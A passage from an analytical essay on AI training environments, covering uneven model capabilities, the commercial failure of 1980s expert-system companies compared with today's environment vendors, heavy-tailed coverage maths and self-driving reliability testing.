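where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how quickly the score changes as the two move apart. For the maths score, Epoch keeps the difficulty and α of each benchmark fixed and finds the capability that best fits the model's maths results. Astra's 170 therefore means that it does as well at maths as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.1, a model at 170 would score about 73% and one at 164 about 60%.

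Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out about 14 months apart, so the six points between Astra's maths and software scores correspond to roughly four months of progress at that pace. The gap is noticeable but not a steep drop. Some of it may be noise, since Epoch will calculate a field's score from as few as two benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models do better at software and worse at maths than their overall scores would suggest. Noise is a less likely explanation here, because the pattern has lasted through most generations of the models. The weakness at maths may be disappearing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their overall scores.

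These figures probably understate jaggedness, because the index measures difficulty by how well other models do. If every model failed at something a ten-year-old finds easy, it would count as difficult and no model would look uneven. Each field also combines many kinds of task, which can hide unevenness within the field. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, which may be true on some benchmarks even though Epoch's combined score puts it behind.

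A model's performance can be uneven even within a single job. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on simulated projects that would take several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra's analysis was better than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had the best presentation of any model.

### Are these the same kind of failure?

A rule either applies or it doesn't, so an expert system can go from expert advice to nonsense in one step. People decline more gradually. Lenat and colleagues observe that when people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on increasingly general knowledge, which is less powerful but still somewhat useful. A language model can do something similar, so it might succeed at an unfamiliar task 30% of the time, or 2%.

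Epoch's smooth curve is weaker evidence of a gradual decline than it looks, because an average can hide a sharp drop. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark might solve every question about half the time, or it might always solve one half of the questions and never the other. In the second case, its success rate falls from 100% to zero between the two halves.

A small decline in a model's success rate per step can also ruin a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the model can't recover from a mistake, and its success at each step is independent of the others. At 98% per step, it finishes the job correctly 67% of the time. At 90%, that falls to 12%. To a customer, the model at 90% looks as brittle as an expert system, although it still does most steps correctly.

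Language models could in principle be better than expert systems at warning users. MYCIN gave a warning when it met a word it didn't know, but not when a rule misfired. A language model can express uncertainty about anything, but it may not do so when it should. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge and measures, among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, which also answered more questions correctly. That is a large improvement within one generation, though 51% is still high. The test covers factual questions, so it may not show how often a model detects its own mistakes in a task such as preparing an expense report.

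Training environments can make this worse. If a verifier gives zero both for a wrong answer and for admitting defeat, a model with a 5% chance of being right has nothing to lose by guessing. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. With a probability *p* of being right, guessing pays only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%. The environment's builder therefore has to decide how much worse a wrong report is than an unfinished one.

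Part of an expert system's boundary was easy to see in advance. MYCIN had a fixed vocabulary, so its builders could print a list of the organisms it covered. It was harder to foresee which rules would misfire, though Lenat had a method for finding some of the cases. His program prompted the person entering a rule to explain every term in it, then searched for ways the assumptions behind those terms could be false. For the rule about the patient's answer, it generated about half a dozen possible failures, including that the patient was lying and that the doctor had misunderstood.

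Nobody can print a similar list for a language model. Developers have to test it to find its weaknesses, and the results may not apply to the next version. A company that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for well-presented reports could have found Astra worse at presenting them, even though Astra is stronger overall.

An expert system's abilities also matched exactly what its builders put in. The link between a model's abilities and its training is harder to establish, partly because the laboratories don't publish full lists of their training tasks. This link is the most important point for anyone buying environments, because more environments will help only if a model's weakness comes from a lack of practice.

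### Why are models jagged?

Missing practice is one possible cause. A model may also lack information that a human worker has, or misread the information it does have. Or its failure may seem odd only because people wrongly assumed that two tasks were alike. A calculator can multiply nine-digit numbers but can't tell whether a restaurant bill looks too high. People don't find this odd, because they don't expect a machine that can multiply to be able to judge prices too.

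These causes can produce the same score. Suppose a model files 80% of expense reports correctly for one company and only 20% for another, although the work looks the same. A few experiments could help explain the gap:

- **Add the missing information.** Perhaps the second company has an unwritten rule that taxis after 9 p.m. count as a staff benefit. If the model's score jumps when the prompt includes this rule, it lacked context and needs no further training.
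- **Change the format.** If the second company's receipts are blurry photographs, somebody can type them out. A jump in the score would then point to perception. Text can cause similar trouble, because models read it in tokens that often contain several letters, which makes it harder to count the letters in a word.
- **Give people the same files.** If accountants who know neither company also do much worse on the second set, the two jobs were never equally hard.
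- **Train on similar work.** One copy of the model practises on expense reports from other companies, and another copy gets the same amount of practice on unrelated tasks. If only the first copy improves at the second company's reports, missing practice was probably part of the problem.

The comparison with unrelated practice matters because almost any extra training might help a little. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that a lack of practice was the only problem. The training might also have fixed a fault in perception, for example by teaching the model to read blurry receipts. Experiments that keep whole environments out of training give better evidence about how far practice carries over.

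MYCIN's third test already included one of these precautions, because the program and the physicians worked from the same summaries. In the first test, specialists had complained that they couldn't get a feel for the patients from a printout of MYCIN's questions and answers. In many comparisons between models and office workers, the model is the one missing information. The worker can remember last month's decision or ask a colleague, while the model gets only a folder of files and a prompt. It's then unclear from a low score whether the model lacks skill or information.

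Astra and the Claude models have opposite strengths and weaknesses, which is some evidence that training matters. If some tasks were harder for every language model, or if people had grouped the tasks badly, the two companies' models would probably have similar strengths. Missing context doesn't explain the difference well, since both should get roughly the same information on the same benchmark. Nor does the ease of checking answers, because laboratories have long trained models on both maths and code with automatic checks. Differences in training are the most natural remaining explanation, but these include the text a model first learned from and the training methods as well as the environments. Weaknesses that all models share could still have any of the four causes.

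A model doing the work of Patel's biologist may lack context as much as practice. If it could read the laboratory's records or ask how a slide was stained, it might need much less special training.

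## Why did the expert-system companies fail, and do environment vendors face the same risks?

Most companies that sold expert-system technology in the 1980s were in financial trouble by the end of the decade. They struggled partly because rule bases were hard to build, but they also lost business to cheaper products and to customers who learned to do the work themselves. Companies that sell training environments already face a version of that last problem, because AI laboratories have begun to build more of their own.

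### What happened to the companies?

The industry sold hardware and software. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) grew out of MIT's AI laboratory and made computers for running Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers. Lisp programs needed more memory and processing power than the shared computers of the 1970s could give each user. Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and Inference Corporation sold shells, which contained an inference engine and tools for writing rules but no rules. A bank that wanted a program to assess loans still had to supply the knowledge about loans.

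Most of the figures in this table come from Phillips's thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), which reconstructs the companies' histories from interviews and press reports.

| Company | High point | Decline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics (computers) | revenue of $114 million in 1986 | product revenue down 45% by 1988 | filed for bankruptcy in January 1993 |
| LMI (computers) | sales of about $26 million in 1986 | unprofitable since 1980 | filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 |
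| Teknowledge (shells) | went public in March 1986 at 81 times annualised earnings | lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988 | merged with another company around the end of 1988; profitable again by the end of 1994 |
| IntelliCorp (shells) | revenue of $22 million and a small profit in 1989 | never profitable again in the 1990s; a $34 million sale of the company fell through in 1991 | moved into software for running businesses |
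| Inference (shells) | won a large contract from American Express in 1986 | consulting brought in all its profit from 1988 to 1990 | moved into call-centre software and went public in 1995 |

LMI's sales figure is its 13% share of a market for Lisp machines that Phillips puts at $200 million.

Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in the 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988, according to Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues in *Symbolics, Inc*. Revenue from services such as training and consulting doubled to $25.5 million, but the increase replaced only a little over a quarter of the lost product revenue. In January 1988 the company was preparing to lay off about 10% of its 730 employees, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. It filed for bankruptcy five years later, partly to escape a ten-year lease on factory space it no longer used, according to the Los Angeles Times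 (1993). A court dismissed the case in May 1996, according to the *Form 8-K* (1996) that Symbolics filed with the US financial regulator.

Teknowledge's sales dropped quickly. Tech Monitor reported sales of about $20.5 million for one financial year, when the company was already finding that the market was growing more slowly than it had expected. Tech Monitor later reported a quarterly loss of $6.7 million on sales of $3.8 million. Teknowledge cut 60 of its 200 jobs and closed its direct sales operation.

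### Which causes mattered most?

Cheaper general-purpose machines explain most of the computer makers' decline. Tom Knight, who designed the original Lisp machine, told Phillips that Symbolics' computers were much better to work with than its rival Sun's, but cost about twice as much. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, so the company would have needed to sell three and a half times as many to keep its revenue steady. Phillips writes that by 1987 it was becoming clear that everyone who wanted a Lisp machine already had one.

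The makers of Lisp machines failed despite a better design because their market was too small to pay for the latest hardware. Withington (1991) says the machines always lagged a few generations behind mass-produced computers. Symbolics had already lost nearly half its product revenue by the time the Los Angeles Times (1989) listed troubled companies across the industry, including Sun, so a general slump in computing doesn't explain the decline.

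Software prices fell too. IntelliCorp charged $60,000 for its shell, KEE, and Teknowledge's cheaper shell cost $12,000. Then Neuron Data released a shell for the Apple Macintosh at about $2,500, and Paperback Software sold one for PCs at $99. Feigenbaum, who helped found both IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, blamed hubris at a 2018 meeting at the Computer History Museum. He said the early companies had wrongly thought their software was very hard to copy.

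Price can't be the whole explanation, though. If cheap shells had simply taken customers from expensive ones, sellers of cheap shells should have flourished. Neuron Data did, and soon made a profit. But *Expert systems—the second wave* (1988), by Johnson, Hewett and colleagues at Ovum, a firm that sold research on the industry, concluded from the sales of $100 shells that there was no mass market for them. The best-selling single-user shells were mid-priced, at $3,000 to $10,000, and in 1987 had overtaken those costing $30,000 to $100,000.

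Customers who bought a cheap shell still had to do the hardest part of the job, which was getting the knowledge to put in it. In *Why Did Expert Systems Decline?*, another session of the museum's meeting, Feigenbaum recalls asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to America. "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge," he replied. Feigenbaum sums up the companies' mistake as "selling reasoning, not answers". Lenat adds that the first thing many customers did with Inference's shell was turn off its advanced features, because they didn't understand them.

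Vendors therefore had to send people to help, which Phillips considers a major weakness in their business. Once a company has written a program, another copy costs almost nothing, but a consultant can serve only a limited number of customers. In the last six months of 1985, half of Teknowledge's sales came from services and only a quarter from software.

Some customers decided they could do without the vendor. NASA, Inference's first customer, needed a version of the shell that would run on a PC, so it built its own copy, CLIPS, and began licensing it cheaply to other companies. Brad Allen, who worked at Inference, says many early customers bought a product to learn about the technology, then concluded that it was too expensive or that they would do the work in-house.

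The evidence that upkeep caused the vendors to fail is weaker, since customers usually paid for it themselves. But upkeep may have discouraged customers from ordering more systems. Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter about the industry, says a rule base would be out of date within a year or two unless somebody maintained it. Brian McCune, who built expert systems for the military, says companies also wanted to earn their money back within a year. He doubts the industry ever learned to calculate for its clients how long that would take.

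Government money made the market look bigger than it was. In the 1980s the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, put $700 million into helping aerospace firms become expert in AI, and many of them bought shells and Lisp machines. Allen recalls that Inference was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as its product shipped. He now calls this an illusion, because nearly all the buyers were early adopters. DARPA began cutting its spending in the late 1980s. Phillips thinks Inference coped better than its rivals because it had struggled to get government work and had to look for private customers.

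Many of the founders at the museum blamed their managers, and IntelliCorp alone went through several chief executives in a few years. The historian Thomas Haigh objected that in relational databases, another 1980s software business, somebody was going to become a billionaire no matter who ran the companies. Bad management can explain why one company loses to another, but it doesn't explain well why no expert-system company succeeded.

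Harmon thinks there was never enough demand for large expert systems, though Lenat and others at the meeting disagreed. Sales of cheap shells support Harmon's view, at least for general-purpose tools. The computer makers could have failed even if expert systems had succeeded. The shell makers' troubles had more to do with the technique, because customers couldn't easily get the knowledge that would have made a shell worth buying.

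### What survived?

Expert systems were spreading among users while their vendors were losing money. In 1988 Johnson and colleagues contacted 29 banks that were leaders in the field and found working expert systems at 19 of them. At least seven of the 12 banks they studied more closely had started using their systems within the previous year. Security Pacific, a California bank, reported that its new fraud detector had prevented $144,000 in losses over one weekend.

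Phillips is more pessimistic and says companies put very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s into use. She blames Lisp, which most corporate programmers didn't know and which made it hard to connect an expert system to a company's other software. Both accounts may be right, since Johnson and colleagues deliberately chose leading-edge banks. Even one successful system could be worth a lot. Inference built a program to help American Express decide whether to approve card purchases, and its productivity savings alone returned 45 to 67% a year on the investment.

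Several vendors later relabelled their products as "business rules" software. Their customers were mostly banks and government bodies that wanted programs to apply the procedures in their manuals. Harmon points out that these procedures were easy to capture because somebody had already written them down. He had heard that the bank Wells Fargo once had 300 people working on such rules. Neuron Data's technology ended up with Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score. So the technique lasted best where it could avoid the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and the vision of every company running several expert systems never came true.

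Some of the software also outlived the hardware companies. In 1986 the group at LMI that made a program for controlling industrial processes left to form Gensym. LMI was bankrupt within a year, but by 1999 Gensym had annual revenue of $35 million.

### Who buys and sells environments?

Environment vendors depend on a few labs. One founder told Barber and Denain that contracts are often worth at least $1 million a quarter, while a researcher at a newer lab had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. Labs can also buy exclusive use of an environment or task, which costs roughly four to five times the non-exclusive price.

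That premium matters a lot because there are so few buyers. If a laboratory pays $1,000 for a task that the vendor may resell, exclusive use would cost it $4,000 to $5,000. The vendor therefore earns more by selling widely only if at least five or six laboratories buy the same task. Such shared demand may become less common. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, an older company that supplies training data, told Kantrowitz that laboratories are diverging, with some concentrating on code and others on office work or consumers.

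Scale AI also competes with the new vendors. In February 2026 Rane said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing have also added environments to their older business of supplying human-made data. One founder told Barber and Denain that their main advantage is that "they have the guys". They can put a large group of accountants or lawyers on a project faster than a lab could hire them.

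The laboratories also compete with their suppliers. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" as laboratories built up their own data teams. Doing the work themselves lets them avoid a vendor's profit margin and keep their training plans secret, and they know some subjects, such as AI research, better than any vendor. Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models, can build tasks from data on how its customers work.

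Investors have kept funding the start-ups anyway. Patronus AI raised $50 million in June 2026 to test AI agents in simulated settings. In July, Bespoke Labs announced $40 million across two rounds, with backers including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Bespoke simulates whole firms, including their code, support tickets, email and chat threads. Plato raised $16 million in October, bringing its total to $19 million, according to Stanciuc. That month, micro1, another training company, said it would spend $1 billion on data from companies to build similar environments, more than fifty times what Plato has raised.

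These sums show what investors expect, not what laboratories will keep buying. Symbolics raised more than $70 million in venture capital and LMI about $40 million.

### Do the same causes apply?

Hardware is the least worrying part of the comparison. An environment doesn't need a special computer, and vendors often deliver it as a Docker container, a standard package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Laboratories should therefore avoid most of the trouble companies had connecting Lisp programs to their other systems.

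The closest equivalent to Sun's cheap workstations is a general-purpose language model that can write tasks. Symbolics couldn't keep up with these workstations because a much larger market was paying for their development. A vendor that has spent years on its own task-building software could be in the same position if the next general-purpose model builds tasks just as well. Its customers, the AI laboratories, would be the first to know because they can use their newest models before releasing them.

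Cheaper production would lower the price of simple tasks first, and harder ones should hold their price for longer. A company with enough Lisp machines had little reason to buy another soon, but a laboratory needs harder tasks as its models improve. This gives environment vendors an advantage over the makers of Lisp machines, as long as the vendors can keep making harder tasks.

Environment vendors also supply much of what the shell makers left to their customers. A bank that bought KEE had to find its own experts, whereas a laboratory that buys an accounting task gets a problem that an accountant has already written, along with the accountant's decision about what counts as a correct answer. Vendors therefore need a lot of skilled labour, as Teknowledge and Inference did for their consulting work. A vendor that resells each task can spread that cost over several customers. One that works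 mainly on exclusive contracts is closer to a consulting firm, and will find it hard to increase revenue without hiring more people.

Buyers of training environments can also judge the product sooner than buyers of expert systems could. Comparing small training runs with and without a vendor's tasks is much easier than working out whether an expert system has improved a bank's lending. Such tests should help good vendors, while poor ones may lose their customers quickly.

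Environment vendors rely on a few customers whose plans can change suddenly, though they don't rely on government research money. Carnegie Group, another maker of expert systems, lost its defence business in 1992, and with it 40% of its revenue. Four years later it lost another 30% when one telecommunications client cancelled a contract. An environment vendor with five equally large customers would lose 20% of its revenue if one of them left. It might lose far more if a fall in AI investment made all five cut their budgets at once.

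The biggest danger for environment vendors seems to be that customers will do the work themselves, and this danger is probably greater than it was for the expert-system companies. Banks and insurers employed few people who could program in Lisp, but AI laboratories employ many excellent programmers, and building a copy of a website is ordinary programming. A laboratory that pays a vendor $1 million a quarter could instead employ ten engineers at $400,000 a year each. A laboratory that wants to keep its plans secret would otherwise need an exclusive contract, so making its own tasks could be worthwhile even at three times the ordinary price.

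The laboratory would still need accountants, lawyers and doctors who can recognise good work in their fields. Few laboratories will want to hire and manage thousands of them for short projects. Vendors that organise these experts therefore seem safer than those that mainly write software, although they would compete with older data companies that are already good at it.

### What would a vendor's failure show?

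If a well-known environment company closes in 2027, the reason may be that its tasks were too poor to improve anyone's model. But it may instead have closed because its largest customer hired a team to make the same tasks, or because a bigger rival undercut it. In either of those last two cases, laboratories would still be using environments, just as American Express could still use its expert system after Inference turned to call centres.

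Even if many environment vendors closed, the reason would be hard to determine without knowing what laboratories spend on their own environment teams. If that spending kept growing while purchases fell, laboratories would have learned to make environments themselves, as NASA learned to make its own expert-system shell. If laboratories cut both, environments might no longer be worth their cost, or they might be working better than almost anyone expected, with models learning so much from each task that laboratories needed fewer tasks.

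Healthy vendors wouldn't settle the question of generalisation either, since even a narrow skill is worth buying if enough customers use it.

A failed environment vendor's work might at least survive more easily than an expert-system company's did. Syntelligence, which sold programs for assessing insurance and loan risks, spent years drawing knowledge out of senior underwriters. After the company was sold off, that knowledge largely disappeared from view. Peter Hart, one of its founders, did not see the program run again until about 25 years later, when he and a former colleague revived it for a court case. If a vendor closes, its customers still have the tasks they bought and the models already trained on them.

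## How much does each added scenario help when rare situations are many?

The argument from precedent assumes that rare cases make up much of the work. If they do, each case a vendor or laboratory prepares will help less than the one before. The size of the drop depends on how quickly situations get rarer when ranked from most to least common. A small mathematical model shows how large the drop can be.

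### Common and rare situations

Suppose a job throws up an endless variety of situations, ranked from the commonest down, and the probability of the *i*-th is proportional to

i^(−a)

where *a* is greater than 1. At a = 2, the tenth situation is a hundredth as common as the first. At a = 1.2, it is about a sixteenth as common. A lower *a* therefore means a heavier tail, in which rare situations together account for more of what happens. Everything after the hundredth situation adds up to 0.6% of the work at a = 2 and 36% at a = 1.2.

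A builder who knows the ranking can prepare the N commonest situations first. The uncovered remainder is the sum of i^(−a) over all the later ones, which is close to the area under the curve x^(−a) from N to infinity. That area is N^(−(a−1))/(a−1), so the remainder falls in proportion to

N^(−(a−1))

To cut it to a tenth, the builder has to multiply N by 10^(1/(a−1)). That means 10 times as many cases at a = 2 and 100,000 times as many at a = 1.2.

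A test car doesn't meet situations in order of rank. It drives around and meets whatever comes. The chance that the next situation is of a kind it has never met is called the unseen mass. A situation with probability *p* fails to appear in *n* encounters with probability (1 − p)^n, and then comes up next with probability *p*. The unseen mass is therefore the sum, over all situations, of

p(1 − p)^n

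Situations with a probability well above 1/n have almost certainly turned up by then, and those well below it almost certainly haven't. The dividing line is near p = 1/n. Leaving out constants, i^(−a) equals 1/n when i = n^(1/a), so *n* random encounters cover roughly the n^(1/a) commonest situations. Putting that number in place of N in the earlier formula gives

n^(−(a−1)/a)

A tenfold cut now takes 100 times as many encounters at a = 2, and a million times as many at a = 1.2. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derives this law for a program that only memorises the right answer for every item it meets. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives it for any learner that masters situations one at a time, and notes that the same formula had already appeared in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work.

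With the constants filled in, the model leaves these shares of the work uncovered:

| Encounters, or cases prepared | a = 2, random | a = 2, commonest first | a = 1.2, random | a = 1.2, commonest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 0.6% | 51% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.006% | 24% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.00006% | 11% | 5.6% |

Random encounters do worse because so many are repeats. At a = 2, the first 10,000 encounters include only about 140 different situations.

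None of this happens when all situations are equally common. With 1,000 such situations, the unseen mass after n encounters falls as e^(−n/1000), so every further 2,300 encounters cut it to a tenth. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects the environment and only secondarily the learner. He also warns that quite different mechanisms produce identical curves, so nobody can infer from a curve how the learner works.

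### What would transfer change?

Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out transfer. The following extension only illustrates what transfer could do, using invented numbers.

If each prepared case also covers 99 others, as in the earlier example of an occupation with a million kinds of case, N cases cover 100N situations, and the remainder falls as (100N)^(−(a−1)). This is the earlier curve multiplied by a constant, 100^(−(a−1)), which is about 0.4 at a = 1.2. The builder needs a hundredth as many cases to reach any target, but cutting the remainder by another factor of ten still takes 100,000 times as many cases as the builder already has.

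Now suppose that transfer widens with experience, so that the first case covers one situation, the tenth covers ten and the thousandth covers a thousand. N cases then cover 1 + 2 + … + N situations, or about N²/2, and the remainder falls as

N^(−2(a−1))

The exponent has doubled, so at a = 1.2 a tenfold cut takes about 316 times as many cases instead of 100,000 times as many. If the situations come up at random and each new kind still adds to the learner's experience, the same cut takes 1,000 times as many encounters instead of a million times as many.

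An experiment showing that practice in some environments helps in others is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether a laboratory can cover the many rare situations. To cover them, later environments would have to help in a wider range of situations than earlier ones did.

The illustration is optimistic because it assumes that transfer always reaches the most common situations not yet covered. Training on a new scenario might mostly help with situations the model could already handle. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses networks that learn artificial languages in which some grammar rules are much rarer than others, and predicts that a network can't deduce the rare rules from the common ones. Even in theory, how a heavy tail slows learning depends on the task. When a network classifies sentences, its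 error falls at the same rate as that of Hutter's memorising program. When it predicts the next word, rare rules raise the level at which the error flattens out but don't change how fast it gets there.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

A single unfamiliar situation can kill someone, so developers need to know how often that will happen before they put many cars on the road. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to find out.

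They started with the easiest case, in which the car never fails. If it fails with probability F per mile, it gets through *n* miles without a failure with probability (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, the developer has to drive until a car that bad would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

For small F, this is very nearly 3/F. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the requirement is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

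Real self-driving cars will have some fatal crashes, and the developer then needs far more data. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which there would be 96 deaths. A fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

The same formula shows that a short demonstration without interventions is weak evidence of reliability. Karpathy recalls a 30-minute ride around Palo Alto in 2013, in a car from the Google project that became Waymo, when nobody had to intervene. Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* quotes him as saying he thought then that self-driving was imminent. If the car averaged 30 miles per hour, it covered 15 miles, which is enough for 95% confidence only that it could average at least five miles between interventions.

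*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all arrived at billions of miles by using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million, which comes from the formula above. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, objects that nobody puts a car on the road without a lot of earlier evidence that it works, so developers should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had.

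The contributor also repeats a point from Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, that such calculations assume nothing changes during the test. This is normally false, because developers update the software and send the cars to new streets, so the early miles are evidence about a somewhat different car on different streets.

A car's failure rate is also a poor guide to how easily the car can be improved. Suppose one car has 10 weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million miles, and another has 100,000 weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion miles. Both cars fail once per million miles, and their developers fix every weakness as soon as it shows up. After 30 million miles, the first car's failure rate has fallen by about 95%. The second car's developers have fixed about 30 weaknesses, but its failure rate has fallen by only 0.03%, because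 its failures are spread across a heavy tail of rare weaknesses.

### Why are rare events hard to learn from?

Rare events are hard to collect, and Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that a network also learns poorly from them when most of its training data is ordinary driving.

Training averages a signal from many examples to decide how to adjust the network's weights. Suppose one example in a million involves danger. The others contribute nothing, on average, to learning how to avoid a crash, but each adds random noise, which can hide the signal from the dangerous ones. Liu and Feng show that if the noise is as strong in ordinary examples as in dangerous ones, ignoring the ordinary examples would leave the average signal unchanged and reduce its variance by a factor of at least a million.

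The obvious remedy is to train only on the dangerous examples, but someone has to identify them. The network needs near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving before another driver did something strange.

Environment builders have a similar problem with tasks the model never passes, but they can swap those for easier ones. Traffic doesn't come sorted by difficulty, so self-driving car developers have had to build tools to sort it.

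### Getting more from each mile

Simulation is the most direct way to get more rare events. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes General Motors' methods. The company varies recorded scenes and also has its software practise decisions, such as when to merge, in a simplified simulator called Boxworld. Boxworld keeps positions, speeds and the rules of the road but leaves out details like puddles and potholes. The company says Boxworld covers 1,000 km per second of processing time on a graphics chip.

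At that speed, one chip could simulate RAND's 275 million miles in about five days. Those miles would show only that the software is safe in Boxworld. If nobody included a burst fire hydrant, the car will never encounter one, however far it drives. A simulator can also represent a situation wrongly, such as by making pedestrians more predictable than they are, and extra miles would then reinforce the mistake.

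General Motors tries to find situations its engineers wouldn't think of. One program gradually changes the shape and position of a simulated car until the perception software has trouble detecting it. Retraining on these distorted cars cut near-miss collisions by more than 30%, according to Snyder, though the company gives few details of the test. Another component estimates when the model is uncertain, so that engineers can find those moments in the recordings. Both help, but the first only produces variations on a car, and the second only finds situations that a vehicle has already encountered.

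Developers can also choose better examples from the data they already have. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers did this at Waymo with more than 14,000 hours of driving, split into ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample of segments, nothing was moving except the Waymo car. The researchers trained a model to predict how likely a segment was to lead to a crash or near miss, using the results of simulations that Waymo had already run on other versions of its software. They then used the model's scores to choose training data for a new planner, the part of the software that decides where to drive.

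| Training data | Test segments with a collision | Test segments with any failure |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| A random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| The easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| The hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| 10%, with a gradual shift to harder segments | 1.25% | 2.92% |

The gradual shift reduced collisions by about 15% compared with using everything. Training on only the hardest segments worked well on hard tests but made the planner worse at easy driving, where it more often left the road or its route. If a laboratory bought only difficult tasks, its model might similarly get worse at routine ones.

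The first two rows of the table don't fit the simple model. Ten times as many random segments should have cut the unseen mass by 68% at a = 2, or by 32% at a = 1.2, but collisions hardly changed. Unfamiliar situations were therefore probably not the main cause of the collisions. Every planner was trained for the same number of steps, so the larger dataset added variety without adding training. A planner that learns by imitating recorded drivers may also have limits that more recordings can't remove.

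Importance sampling makes it cheaper to measure rare failures. The simulator produces a dangerous event much more often than it really happens, and the developer then gives each result a lower weight to correct for this. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on one trip in 100,000, and the simulator makes it happen on one trip in 10. Each such trip then counts as only 1/10,000 of a trip. If 10,000 simulated trips include 1,000 such pedestrians and 20 crashes with them, the estimated real rate is

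20 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 0.0000002

or one crash in 5 million trips. Without importance sampling, the simulator would need about 100 million trips to produce 20 of these crashes.

The estimate depends on the figure of one in 100,000. If pedestrians actually step out ten times as often, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The method is also less reliable for complicated scenes. If a simulator doubles the probability of each of 20 independent details, a scene that contains them all gets a weight of about one in a million. Other scenes get far larger weights, so a few results can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng note that the error can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why developers have mostly used importance sampling for short scenes with few moving objects.

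Good selection can move a developer from the random columns of the coverage table towards the columns that take the most common situations first. At a = 1.2, about 35,000 well-chosen cases cover as much as a million random encounters. A developer who also considers how dangerous each case is can avoid even more crashes. But even with perfect ranking by frequency, cutting the uncovered share by another factor of ten takes 100,000 times as many cases, and no selection method can choose a situation that nobody has recorded or imagined.

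### Does each nine cost the same?

Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has a simpler rule for how long such projects take. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he told Patel that progress is a "march of nines" in which each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% is the third. He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. He expects AI agents to need about a decade of similar work before they can do the job of an employee or intern.

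Each nine cuts failures to a tenth, so we can use the formulas to check the rule that every nine takes equal work. If failures came only from unfamiliar situations, the rule would be exactly right for the uniform job, where each nine takes another 2,300 encounters, but far too optimistic for a job with a heavy tail. At a = 2, the first three nines take about 48, 4,800 and 480,000 random encounters. At a = 1.2, the first nine takes about 1.8 million and the second 1.8 trillion.

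Karpathy was talking about effort, though, and as a team's fleet and simulators grow, it can process more situations with the same effort. Two or three nines in five years is roughly one every two years. At a = 2, a team could keep that pace if the number of random encounters it processed grew tenfold each year, or if the number of well-chosen cases roughly tripled. That seems possible for a company whose fleet and computers are growing quickly. At a = 1.2, the number of well-chosen cases would have to grow more than 300-fold each year, which no company could sustain for long. If Karpathy's memory is about right, then either the tail of driving situations is closer to a = 2 than to 1.2, or what Tesla's software learned from some situations helped increasingly with others.

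This is a rough test. Karpathy isn't sure how many nines there were, and he didn't define failure. Cars also fail in familiar situations and sometimes handle unfamiliar ones. His rule is best read as one experienced engineer's impression that the later nines don't get easier, which the formulas support. It gives little reason to expect a decade in particular, and he told Patel that the figure came from his general intuition after about 15 years in the field.

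### How far does office work resemble driving?

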